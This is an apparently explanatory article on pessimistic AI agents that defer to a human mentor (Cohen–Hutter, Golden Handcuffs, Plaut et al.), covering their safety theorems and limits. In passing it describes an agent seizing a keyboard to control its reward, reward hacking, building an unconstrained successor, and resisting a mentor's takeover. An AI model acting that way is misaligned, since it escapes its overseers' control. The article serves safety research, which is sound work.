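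Let the van be certain that the mentor would take the shortcut, and let Z be uniform between 0 and 2. At β = 0.95, Y is 0.6. The van draws model A with probability 0.6, which makes X = 0.9, and the noise is smaller than the difference of 0.3 with probability 0.15. It draws B with probability 0.3, which makes X = 0.8, and the noise is smaller than 0.2 with probability 0.1. If it draws C, X is 0 and it never defers. The total probability of deferring is

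0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.12

At β = 0.85 the van would take the shortcut anyway, and the same calculation gives 0.03.

So at β = 0.95 the van takes the detour about seven times out of eight, and otherwise lets the mentor drive. Suppose model C predicts that the van is certain to crash on the shortcut, but the mentor drives through safely. That eliminates C. If A and B predicted the safe trip equally well, their shares become two thirds and one third, and from then on the van takes the shortcut itself, still at β = 0.95. The agent thus escapes the loop in which a pessimist never crosses the bridge and so never learns that it is safe. But if C is the true model, the mentor's trip wrecks the van, because the agent avoids the risk only when it chooses for itself.

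The agent will sometimes defer for even a slight expected gain, because the noise can be arbitrarily small. But the noise is always positive, so the agent defers less often as the gain shrinks. With the uniform noise above, the agent defers 1% of the time when the gain is 0.02.

Since X can exceed Y by at most 1, this comparison never makes the van defer more than half the time, which would not be enough in an emergency. Suppose a flood has also cut the detour in model C. At β = 0.95, every plan then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the van has no basis for choosing among them. Cohen and Hutter therefore add the *zero condition*, under which the agent always defers if Y is 0. To keep the agent from getting stuck in this condition, the designers must keep the rewards it actually receives at or above some small positive number. The agent still considers a reward of 0 possible, even though it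 never receives one.

### Why the agent will not go first

In the theory, an *event* E is a set of histories that each end in an action. E happens when the agent or the mentor takes an action that completes one of these histories. For example, E could be "the van drives into standing water." By the *Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem*, the probability that the agent will ever cause E without the mentor having caused it first goes to 0 as β approaches 1.

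The proof uses a copy of the true world-model that is identical until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Until E happens, both models give every observation the same probability, so each Bayesian update multiplies their shares by the same factor and the ratio between them stays at its initial value, c_E. If the copy starts with a millionth of the true model's share, it still has a millionth of it after ten years of driving without an accident.

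If β is high enough, the copy is always in M(β). The agent assigns less than 1 − β of its belief in total to the models it leaves out, so it cannot leave out a model to which it assigns 1 − β or more.

If a plan's next action would cause E, the plan earns nothing from then on in the copy, so its pessimistic value is 0. If some other plan has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. If no plan does, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses. The agent doesn't cause E in either case.

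The argument can fail only through bad luck. A false model may happen to predict a run of observations better than the true one does, in which case the true model's share falls, and the copy's share falls with it. A standard inequality from probability theory limits this. If the true model μ starts with a share w(μ), the chance that its share *ever* falls to w(μ)/c or lower is at most 1/c. For the copy to drop out of M(β), the true model's share has to fall to (1 − β)/c_E or lower. Substituting this into the inequality gives

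probability of failure ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

The bound covers the agent's entire lifetime, however long that is.

The copy must also be on the agent's list of world-models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within a given budget of time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can check without pushing the copy over that budget. If the budget is polynomial time, for instance, any event that a program can check in polynomial time qualifies.

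Designers do not have to write down the event they want the agent to avoid. In his February 2020 post announcing *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" and says that designers need only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the event. Delayed harm can also be described as an event, such as "The agent takes an action that will eventually cause a flood with probability at least p", which happens as soon as the agent acts. But detecting water on the road takes much less computation than calculating that an action will lead to a flood next year, so recognising the flood-causing action may take more computation than the limit allows.

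The theorem gives the van some protection at the flooded underpass, even though its designers never thought of floods, because the van's list includes a copy for "the van enters standing water", along with copies for a vast number of other events. The amount of protection depends on how long a program must be to tell water from dry road on camera. If a short program is enough, a simplicity-favouring prior will give the copy a reasonable share. If the two look so alike that only a long program can separate them, c_E is tiny and the van may drive into the water.

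### How close to 1 must β be?

Suppose designers want at most a 1% chance of failure, the true model starts with w(μ) = 0.01, and c_E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Then

1 − β = 0.01 × 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰

The agent must therefore plan for models that together cover all but one ten-billionth of its belief. A pessimism level of 95% or 99% is far too low.

The figure 2⁻²⁰ is generous. Under a prior that halves a model's share for every extra bit of program, it corresponds to a description of E that adds only 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. Longer descriptions require a much higher β.

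| Extra bits to describe E | Equivalent length of text | Required 1 − β |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 to 3 characters | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 12 to 13 characters | 10⁻³⁴ |
| 1,000 | 125 characters | 10⁻³⁰⁵ |

Cohen and Hutter think the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks. The mentor can act for a long time first, and the agent can then use the resulting posterior as its new prior, which gives the true model a much larger share. Raising w(μ) from 0.01 to 0.5 makes the requirement fifty times weaker. But this does not improve c_E, because the copy fits the mentor's data exactly as well as the true model does, so their shares rise together.

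More hopefully, the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The proof relies on one unlikely model, but in practice a much likelier model may also predict a bad outcome from E. Cohen gives the example of an agent on a computer in Oxford that has two hypotheses about its reward. Under the first, the reward depends on how satisfied its human operators are, and under the second, on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that includes both hypotheses expects the takeover to make the operators unhappy, so the takeover has a low pessimistic value. If the agent assigns the first hypothesis a 5% probability, β = 0.95 is enough to include it.

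Cohen therefore expects that a much lower β than the theorem requires would prevent this kind of behaviour. He and Hutter present this argument as informal, and they recommend demanding more rigour of reassuring arguments than of worrying ones. By that standard, the table above is the safer guide to what they have established.

### Catching up with the mentor

Two results hold with probability 1 for any fixed β between 0 and 1. The value of the agent's own plan eventually comes within any given margin of the mentor's value or exceeds it, and the chance that the agent defers at a given step goes to 0.

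To see why, suppose the first claim is false, so that the mentor's policy is better than the agent's by some fixed margin infinitely often. On those occasions, the agent defers with a probability that does not shrink to 0. For every number k, it therefore sees the mentor act for k steps in a row infinitely often. From these demonstrations, all the models in M(β) learn to predict accurately what happens when the agent follows the mentor for k steps. If the mentor's advantage came from rewards within those k steps, the agent's pessimistic calculation would show it, and the agent would do the same itself. So the advantage must come from rewards more than k steps away, however large k is. But discounting makes distant rewards worth very little. With γ = 0.9, everything from 44 steps ahead onwards adds less than 0.01 to a policy's value. For large enough k, the remaining rewards are too small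 to account for the margin, which is a contradiction.

Once the mentor has no advantage, the noise outweighs whatever small differences remain, and the probability of deferring falls toward 0. The zero condition also eventually stops applying, because the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own value converges to the true value, which the minimum reward keeps above 0.

The proof gives no timescale, and its reasoning suggests that the wait could be extremely long. The agent decides separately at each step whether to defer. If it defers with probability 0.12 each time, it will defer ten times in a row about once in 1.6 billion attempts. The proof does not show that this agent will piece together a ten-step manoeuvre from shorter demonstrations, though a learner often could.

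Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite performance bounds, but in 2020 they knew of none for agents in fully general environments, where traps make ordinary regret bounds impossible. A general class of world-models also includes hypotheses that take a very long time to rule out. Ebtekar and Cohen cite the 2020 paper for the point that, under a universal prior, an agent's confidence that "all future rewards will be non-negative" can grow more slowly than any computable function. Their own 2026 agent, which replaces the worst case over models with the threat of one very bad reward, has a convergence rate. They also describe the older agent as more complicated, and note that its safety bound is looser because it depends on the complexity of the environment. Plaut and colleagues study a narrower setting in which an agent can transfer what it learns between similar states, which makes it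 possible to limit queries in finite time.

The agent can also keep asking its mentor forever even as the probability of asking falls to zero. If it asked with probability 1/t at step t, it would ask about 14 times in its first million steps and would never stop asking. With probability 1/√t, it would ask about 2,000 times in those steps.

The theorem is also lenient, because it compares the agent's plan with what the mentor could achieve *from the current situation*. An agent already in hell therefore has no regret, since the mentor could do no better from there. Protection against traps comes from the precedent theorem and the mentor's good sense.

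### Doing better than the mentor

If the agent could only match its mentor, a designer might as well build an imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that uses a similar kind of pessimism. It keeps its most probable models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator then turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

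They tested it on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the travel agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation. No client quit.

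Unlike an imitator, Cohen and Hutter's reward-seeking agent need not copy its mentor's weaknesses. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½, so the mentor's value is always ¾. They prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half for every β.

The proof uses the requirement that the agent's value be close to ¾ or higher at *every* late step. An agent that alternated between heads and tails would fail this requirement whenever it was about to choose tails, because the lower reward would come first and count for more. With γ = 0.9, its value at those steps would be 0.737. To keep its value high enough, the agent has to choose heads more often than tails.

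This proves that improvement is possible, but the guaranteed improvement is small. At γ = 0.9, the proof guarantees only about 51% heads, while the best policy chooses heads every time. The agent would probably do much better than 51%, since it can see that heads pays more, but a high β may still limit how often it chooses heads. A run of 60 heads is a simple event that the coin-flipping mentor would almost never produce, so by the precedent theorem a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably choose tails after 59 heads in a row.

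For realistic tasks, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. They ask how often people fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what those people have observed. They hesitantly answer "very often", and an agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit such patterns. But the precedent theorem's safety guarantee needed 1 − β to be around 10⁻¹⁰ even for a very simple event. An agent that cautious can rely only on patterns that are almost certain, and people are less likely to have missed those.

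### What the mentor has to get right

The coin example also shows that trusting the mentor is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose an observer watches the flips and compares two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it is slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the bias. With the pessimistic agent, the observer eventually becomes that sure with probability 1, whatever β is.

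The precedent theorem covers this event too, since a short program can check for it. At a high enough β, the agent probably won't make the choice that first convinces the observer. But the event is certain to happen, so the mentor probably makes that choice instead. The agent's earlier choices have left the observer almost convinced, and one ordinary coin flip by the mentor is then enough to convince it.

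A mentor who would never cause a catastrophe when acting alone may thus cause one after taking over from the agent. For example, the van might drive down a narrow mountain track without taking any single unprecedented action, then hand over control at a spot the driver would never have reached alone. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same issue for their own agent, whose mentors inherit the consequences of other policies' actions. They say researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors to stay safe.

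In another respect, the theorem assumes less about the mentor than many oversight schemes do. In some of those schemes, a human must recognise the agent's dangerous actions and stop them in time. Here the mentor only has to avoid causing the catastrophe. A careful driver may have no idea that a certain sequence of radio commands would disable the brakes on every van in the fleet, but is very unlikely to send that sequence by chance.

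Each action by the mentor also sets precedents. If the driver crosses a frozen lake once in January, "the van drives on the lake" now has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing it. "The van drives on the lake in March" is still unprecedented, but its description is longer, so the agent needs a higher β to avoid it.

### The true model and the computing bill

The guarantees also assume that one of the agent's world-models is exactly right. If none is, w(μ) is 0 and the failure bound gives no protection. Cohen and Hutter regard the assumption as harmless for a list that contains every computable world-model. The precedent theorem also requires the list to contain the copy for every event the theorem covers. The van that gave each bridge a single fixed skid probability would not meet this requirement, because none of its hypotheses has rewards that collapse after a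 particular event.

Including so many models makes the agent impossible to run on interesting problems. To estimate values to within 0.01 at γ = 0.9, the algorithm in the paper's appendix looks 44 steps ahead through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards. With only two of each, there are 8⁴⁴ sequences, or about 5 × 10³⁹, and the agent has to evaluate each one under every model in M(β).

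That algorithm also differs from the agent in the theorems. It picks the worst model at every step, whereas the definition picks one worst model for the whole plan. This lets the planner combine dangers that no single model contains, as with the two bridges, only one of which had a defect. The precedent argument still holds, because any plan whose next action causes E scores 0 if the copy is in the set. It is unclear whether the performance proof also holds.

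Cohen has suggested a rougher approximation, in which an adversary looks for a simple world-model that fits past observations well but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. He warns that researchers may never find a practical approximation that keeps the safety results.

### Would a safe agent ever act on its own?

Rohin Shah, summarising the work for the Alignment Newsletter, objected in a comment on Cohen's post that pessimism may not be able to rule out all catastrophes and still leave an agent useful enough to replace other methods. He credited Cohen with the point that if designers set β high enough to be confident of safety, the agent may end up always deferring to the mentor. Shah still valued the work for showing that an agent can avoid drastic actions in new situations without anyone having specified what is bad.

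Cohen wrote that he was unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. A more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and it would almost certainly be less likely to surpass a human, though he had not tried to prove this. A safe version might "never learn to be particularly superhuman".

Taken literally, the objection that the agent defers permanently contradicts the theorem, because the query probability goes to 0 for every β below 1. In the same comment, Shah said the agent makes finitely many queries, which is more than the paper proves. The objection makes more sense as a concern about how long the deferral lasts, since a van that needs its driver for the next thousand years is useless even if it no longer needs one afterwards.

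How long the agent defers to its mentor depends on which models it has to rule out. Some make slightly worse predictions about everyday driving than the true model, and these are fairly easy to rule out. If a model gives each observation 1% less probability than the true model does, its weight relative to the true model falls to a twentieth of its initial value after about 300 observations, and to 10⁻¹⁰ of that value after about 2,300. Much greater pessimism therefore requires less than eight times as much data.

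The difficult rivals are the models that predict nothing unusual until some event occurs. Some of these events are unavoidable. In one model, for example, all rewards stop at noon on the first Monday in March. At that time, every action has a pessimistic value of 0, so the van defers. The mentor drives on and the reward arrives as usual, which rules out the model. But Shah's objection is strongest here, because at 1 − β = 10⁻¹⁰ the van's belief could include almost ten billion models with a share larger than that, and each could require a separate query.

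Other events are avoidable, such as delivering to a street for the first time. The van doesn't have to defer to the mentor over these, because it can stay on streets where the mentor has already driven. It may do so forever, working independently and competently but never trying anything better. This is closer to what Cohen describes, and it is consistent with the theorems, which only guarantee that the agent matches the mentor.

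In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes ways to reduce the drawbacks of pessimism. Training data can show that some actions have turned out fine, which stops an adversary from making them look disastrous. Designers can look for ways to make harmful models more complex, so that less pessimism is enough to keep the agent safe. They can also make the agent pessimistic about only some questions. For instance, it could assume the worst about whether it is lying but stay neutral about far-fetched questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

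Selective pessimism would eliminate most of the absurd worst cases the van considers, but someone has to choose which questions it should be pessimistic about. The original design was attractive because it required no list of dangers, and a van that is pessimistic only about collisions and theft is again unprotected at the flooded underpass.

Cohen adds that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, the failure is graceful rather than catastrophic. This is true of a van that waits at the depot for its driver, but less true of one that stops in the fast lane to ask for help. The agent's definition assumes that the mentor always answers within a single step, and a real mentor may take longer.

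## Can the possibility of one very bad reward replace worst-case planning?

A worst-case planner has to decide which world-models to include and then find the worst one for every plan. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler design, the Golden Handcuffs agent, which averages over all its world-models and maximises expected reward like any Bayesian agent. It is cautious because some of its world-models include a reward of −L, where L is a large number the designers choose, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

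Suppose L is 999 and the van earns 0.8 per step on its usual route. A new route would earn 0.95, but the van assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a world where taking it brings −999 at every step from then on. The new route's value is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.001 × 999, or about −0.05, so the van stays on the usual route. If the worst reward it considered possible were 0, the new route would be worth 0.949 and the van would switch. With L = 999, the van would switch for a gain of 0.15 only if the probability of the bad world were below about 0.015%.

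The name refers to an employee whose pay is too good to risk losing. Designers can get the same effect without negative numbers by letting the agent believe that rewards can range from 0 to 1 and scaling the true rewards to between 0.999 and 1.

### When a mentor takes over

Avoiding new things is no help when every available action looks dangerous. At each step, the agent therefore calculates the expected value of its best plan, and if the result is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. Ebtekar and Cohen call this the safety trigger. If the agent gives permanent −L a probability of p, then even with perfect rewards in every other case the value is at most

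(1 − p) − pL = 1 − (L + 1)p

This reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). At L = 999, a 0.2% chance is enough. A single −999 followed by perfect rewards lowers the value much less, because at γ = 0.99 the value is an average over roughly the next 100 steps. Such a one-off loss on the next step would need a 20% chance to set off the trigger.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, if no mentor is already in control, the agent starts a *rollout* with probability t^(−1/3). It draws a mentor according to preset weights and lets that mentor act for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The table uses γ = 0.99 and ignores the safety trigger.

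| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of the rollout | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 steps | 4% |

At ten steps per second, the billionth step comes after about three years of non-stop driving, and mentors would still be in control a quarter of the time. The rollouts have to be long because some strategies yield reward only after many steps. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* decides again at every step whether to defer, so it rarely observes a long manoeuvre from start to finish.

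### Measuring how new a moment is

The safety theorem needs a definition of novelty that does not depend on a list of dangers. Ebtekar and Cohen use *stopping complexity*, an idea from Vovk and Pavlovic. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains it with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the Nth exit" needs more digits the further away the exit is, but "take the first exit after the first bridge" is equally short wherever the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver would have to know what comes later.

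The stopping complexity of a moment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment, without seeing anything after it. If a short program can recognise snow, the van's first snowfall has a low stopping complexity and counts as novel. Most moments have no such distinguishing feature, so the shortest program for one of them may just count steps. Andreev and colleagues prove that, for any n, fewer than 2ⁿ moments in a history have a stopping complexity below n, however long the history is. So fewer than 1,024 of the van's moments can have a stopping complexity below 10 bits.

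Counting also limits complexity. Writing down the number of the van's billionth step takes about 30 bits, plus some overhead to mark where the number ends. No moment up to then, including those when nothing happened, can have a complexity much above that. If a program needs thousands of bits to recognise water on camera, the first encounter with standing water will not stand out.

### Why the optimising policy does not go first

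The proof relies on AIXI's universal prior, which gives exponentially less weight to more complex environments, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. One way to draw an environment from this prior is to run a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips.

Some of these random programs combine an ordinary world with an alarm, a second program that reads the history as it grows. Until the alarm halts, the combined program outputs whatever the ordinary world would produce. If it halts, every later reward is −L. Joining the two parts takes a fixed instruction of b bits.

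Like the copy in the 2020 agent's precedent theorem, the combined program can't lose ground to the ordinary world inside it until its alarm halts. Let M be the probability that a randomly written alarm halts at exactly the present moment. If the stopping complexity is K, then M is at least 2^(−K). The agent has to give permanent −L, starting now, a probability of at least 2^(−b) × M. By the earlier formula, its value is therefore at most

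1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−b) × M

When M is at least 2^(b+1)/(L + 1), this is −1 or lower and a mentor takes over. The same calculation applies just after a possible action. The optimising policy is in control only when its best action has a value above −1, so that action can't lead to a moment when M is that high.

Now take any event E that a program of K(E) bits can recognise. Adding a short instruction turns this into a program that halts when E first happens, so that moment has a stopping complexity of at most K(E) plus a constant. The corollary follows. If

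L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C)

then the optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor has done so. The constant C depends on the choice of universal computer but not on E or L. Ebtekar and Cohen do not estimate it.

The 2020 proof used only a copy of the true world-model. Here every world-model has its own copies with alarms, so the true model's share of belief no longer matters, and the guarantee has no probability of failure.

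A larger L requires more than one precedent. The optimising policy can trigger E for the nth time only if n × log₂²(n + 1) exceeds L/2^(K(E)+C). If L is a thousand times the minimum, mentors must have driven across the frozen lake 36 times before the van may do so on its own.

The theorem covers new observations as well as new actions. If something simple and unprecedented happens to the van, a mentor takes over before the van responds. Ebtekar and Cohen see this as protection against reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well. A mentor gets control as soon as a simple catastrophic event occurs and can shut the agent down if necessary, though for some catastrophes this may be too late.

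### The price of a large L

If rewards never fall below 0, the safety trigger can't keep going off forever. Each time the agent predicts a negative reward and doesn't get one, that is evidence against the models that predicted it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the probabilities the agent assigns to a negative or missing reward on the next step, summed over its whole life, have an expected total of at most ln(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is the agent's initial probability for the true model. For w(μ) = 2⁻⁵⁰, this bound is about 35.

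To set off the trigger, these probabilities have to be large enough for L to drag the value down to −1. The agent also looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead instead of one. The expected number of steps on which it defers for safety is therefore at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ))

With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 2⁻⁵⁰, this is about 3.5 million steps, or four days at ten steps per second. The bound is finite and computable from L because it concerns only the near future.

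Four days is acceptable, but L = 999 may protect against almost nothing, since it covers only events for which K(E) + C is below 10 bits. Each further bit in the shortest description of E doubles both the L required and the bound on deferrals, so ten more bits would turn four days into about eleven years.

That is only an upper bound, and the agent might defer much less. But the corollary also implies a minimum amount of deferral. "The agent acts" is a very simple event, and its nth occurrence is step n. An L big enough to cover a complex event is also big enough to make every early step count as novel, so the optimising policy can't act for some time. The table shows how long this lasts when L is the smallest value that covers an event E, given how many bits longer E's description is than the description of "the agent acts".

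| Extra bits to describe E | Steps before the optimising policy can act | At ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,500 | 11 minutes |
| 40 | 1.2 billion | about 4 years |
| 100 | 2 × 10²⁶ | about 5 × 10¹⁷ years |

No experience can shorten these periods, because the argument holds for every history. As with the 2020 agent, the guarantee is practical only for events with extremely short descriptions. A designer could shorten the descriptions by using a universal computer with image recognition built in. But someone has to choose which concepts to build in, and dangers that those concepts don't cover would still have long descriptions.

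The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so the agent may still be cautious about more complex dangers at a moderate L. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to show whether the trade-off between safety and performance can be good enough for real tasks.

### Keeping up with the best mentor

The capability theorem compares how well the agent and its mentors would do from the agent's current situation. For any margin ε, Ebtekar and Cohen count the steps at which some mentor of non-negligible weight would do better than the agent by at least ε. The expected number of such steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). If it were exactly T^(2/3), there would be 10,000 such steps in the first million and a million in the first billion, so their share would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

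The 2020 agent had only one mentor and no convergence rate. With several mentors, Golden Handcuffs has to keep up with whichever is best in the current situation. For example, one mentor may be good on motorways and another in narrow streets. But the safety guarantee is only as good as the least careful mentor, because any of them can set a precedent.

The rate omits very large constants. Ebtekar and Cohen also give an explicit bound on the sum of the squared gaps between the best mentor's value and the agent's. Each squared gap is at most 1, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. For one mentor, L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 2⁻⁵⁰, this takes about 3 × 10²⁴ steps. Doubling L multiplies that figure by about 64. The agent may well learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will learn within any practical time.

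### How close is this to worst-case planning?

Golden Handcuffs avoids the abrupt switches of the 2020 agent because each world-model's influence is proportional to its share of belief. At L = 999, a model that predicts permanent −L lowers a plan's value by about 1 if its share is 0.1%, and by about 0.1 if its share is 0.01%. The agent also never has to search for the worst model.

In one variant, the two approaches coincide. Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Most researchers interpret this as the agent's death, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as ignorance about what happens next. They treat the incomplete probabilities as a credal set and value plans with the Choquet integral, which assigns the missing probability to the worst outcome. Ebtekar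 and Cohen point out that their agent could use this method if designers limited modelled rewards to between 0 and 1 and counted every missing reward as −L. With L = 999, if 0.2% of the probability is missing and all other rewards are perfect, the value is 0.998 − 0.002 × 999 = −1, which is the trigger level.

Wyeth and Hutter add that reading the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, because someone who does not know what fills the gap could just as well spread the missing probability over all outcomes. The designers therefore choose −L for safety, not because the evidence supports expecting it.

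*Take over my project*, an informal forum post, conjectures that maximising expected reward under a universal prior leads to pessimistic planning, but it offers only unfinished notes towards a proof. The conjecture is modelled on a result about running time. If an algorithm's inputs come from a universal distribution, its average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time, because the worst input has a short description ("the worst input for this algorithm") and so isn't rare. Golden Handcuffs does not rely on the conjecture, because L is designed to make bad cases weigh heavily in the expected reward.

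### Good surprises and successors

A new event lowers the agent's expected value whether it is good or bad, so the agent avoids some harmless actions. The van would treat the first use of a newly opened bypass like the first use of a flooded road, if both are equally easy to describe. It can use the bypass once mentors have used it often enough.

Some events have no precedent because no mentor can achieve them. Suppose E is "all parcels delivered by noon", and no human driver could ever manage it. An L large enough to cover E stops the optimising policy from being the first to achieve it. The agent can still beat its mentors in ways that don't amount to a simple new event, such as saving a few seconds at each stop. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest remedying this with more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe.

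They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The corollary covers the first launch of a successor if a short program can recognise it. But a successor might be spread over many ordinary-looking commands, and recognising it could take a very long program.

A related weakness is that the agent plans as if its optimising policy will stay in control forever. This gives it no reason to resist a mentor's takeover in advance, but if it learned that takeovers happen and reduce its reward, it might try to prevent them. Ebtekar and Cohen discuss this problem for agents designed to ignore their own off switch. They expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust because its trigger is internal, and a mentor can step in when something unexpected goes wrong.

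### Replacing the ideal predictor with a trained one

Nobody can run the agent as defined, because no program can compute its prior exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate the prior well enough to replace it. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) worked out how this substitution would affect the deferral rule in a simplified setting with fixed-length episodes.

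Suppose the trained predictor's probability for any event, under any plan, is within e of the ideal one. The predicted value can then be wrong by as much as (L + 1)e. At L = 999, an error of 0.1 percentage points can shift the predicted value by 1, so the agent might predict 0 when the true value is −1 and fail to defer. Suwandi corrects for this by raising the threshold by (L + 1)e, which guarantees that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. But if e is 0.2 percentage points, the raised threshold is 1, the highest possible value, and the agent defers at every step. A larger L requires proportionally more accurate probabilities.

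Average accuracy in training doesn't guarantee this. If the agent reaches a situation in only 1% of training episodes, the predictor's error there, measured as excess prediction loss, can be 100 times its average error per episode. Suwandi proves that this penalty is unavoidable in general, and it affects the rare situations the safety trigger exists for. The penalties for rare worlds and rare actions can also multiply. If a world has a prior share of one in 1,000, and training covers a route in it 100 times less often than the deployed agent takes that route, the error there can be up to 100,000 times the average.

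A planner also tends to choose actions whose rewards its predictor overestimates. In one of Suwandi's examples, adapted here to 20 steps, an agent makes a two-way choice at each step, which gives about a million possible sequences. The predictor is right about all but one. It predicts a 3/4 chance of reward for that one, but the true chance is 1/4. Random training almost never reaches that sequence, so the average error is tiny. All the other sequences have a 1/2 chance of reward, so the planner picks the one the predictor overestimates.

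A trained agent can defer exactly when the ideal one does and still be less safe. Suwandi considers two equally likely worlds. In one, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The actions tie under the ideal planner, and its tie-breaking rule selects A. If a trained predictor overrates B even slightly, the planner takes B instead. Both planners expect a reward of about ½, well above the threshold in the example, so neither defers. But if the first world is the real one, the trained planner always fails, while the ideal one never does. Suwandi notes that this does not contradict Ebtekar and Cohen's theorems, which assume an exact predictor. A trained version would need its own guarantee for the actions it takes between deferrals.

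## How often must a cautious learner ask for help?

Cohen and Hutter's agent and Golden Handcuffs both consider every computable world-model, which is one reason it is hard to prove when they will stop needing their mentors. Benjamin Plaut and his co-authors make the narrower assumption that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. This lets them quantify how many questions an agent has to ask.

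### Survival as a product

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff at each step as the probability that the agent's action avoids a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the probability of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through minus the agent's.

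Sublinear regret, the usual standard, is too weak here. Suppose an agent built to run for T steps takes a 1/√T risk of a fatal mistake at each step. Over 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step and the chance of survival is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Over a million steps, the risk per step falls to 0.1%, but the chance of survival is even smaller. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to approach zero as T grows.

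The agent never observes its payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely does not learn how close the trip came to disaster. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what it would do in the current situation, and the agent then does the same. For the agent to become self-sufficient, its number of queries must grow more slowly than T.

### When a few questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, if any agent's queries grow more slowly than the number of time steps T, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. In that case, the agent is almost certain not to survive, while the mentor is certain to, even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will face.

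In the construction, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the agent has two actions. An adversary divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The risk rises from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle. Which action is safe varies independently between sections, so the mentor's answer about one section doesn't help the agent in any other.

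Suppose there are a million steps, 20,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and the risk rises by one unit per unit of distance. The agent knows nothing about at least 95% of the sections and chooses wrongly there about half the time. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of only one in 80,000, but the agent makes about 475,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 0.3%. The adversary has to choose the number of sections carefully, because with only 1,000 the agent could ask once in each and make no more mistakes. With a million, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that the agent would survive about 88% of the time.

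The mentor in this example follows a policy made of 20,000 unrelated parts. The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a simpler class, which the agent knows. A standard measure of a class's complexity is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The class of rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than d metres" has VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes for an obstacle at 40 metres but not for one at 20. In the construction with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as T increases.

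If the VC dimension is finite, Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm whose regret and query rate both go to zero, provided the situations are somewhat random. This means that the probability of any group of situations is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under some baseline distribution. If an adversary can choose every situation, the proof requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on even the best learner. The braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep presenting a distance halfway between the longest one at which the mentor has braked and the shortest one at which it hasn't, and the learner may guess wrong each time.

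If a learner can ask a mentor for help and apply the answers to similar situations, avoiding catastrophe is in principle no harder than ordinary online learning, where every mistake is recoverable. The two problems otherwise require the same conditions.

### Asking when the nearest example is too far away

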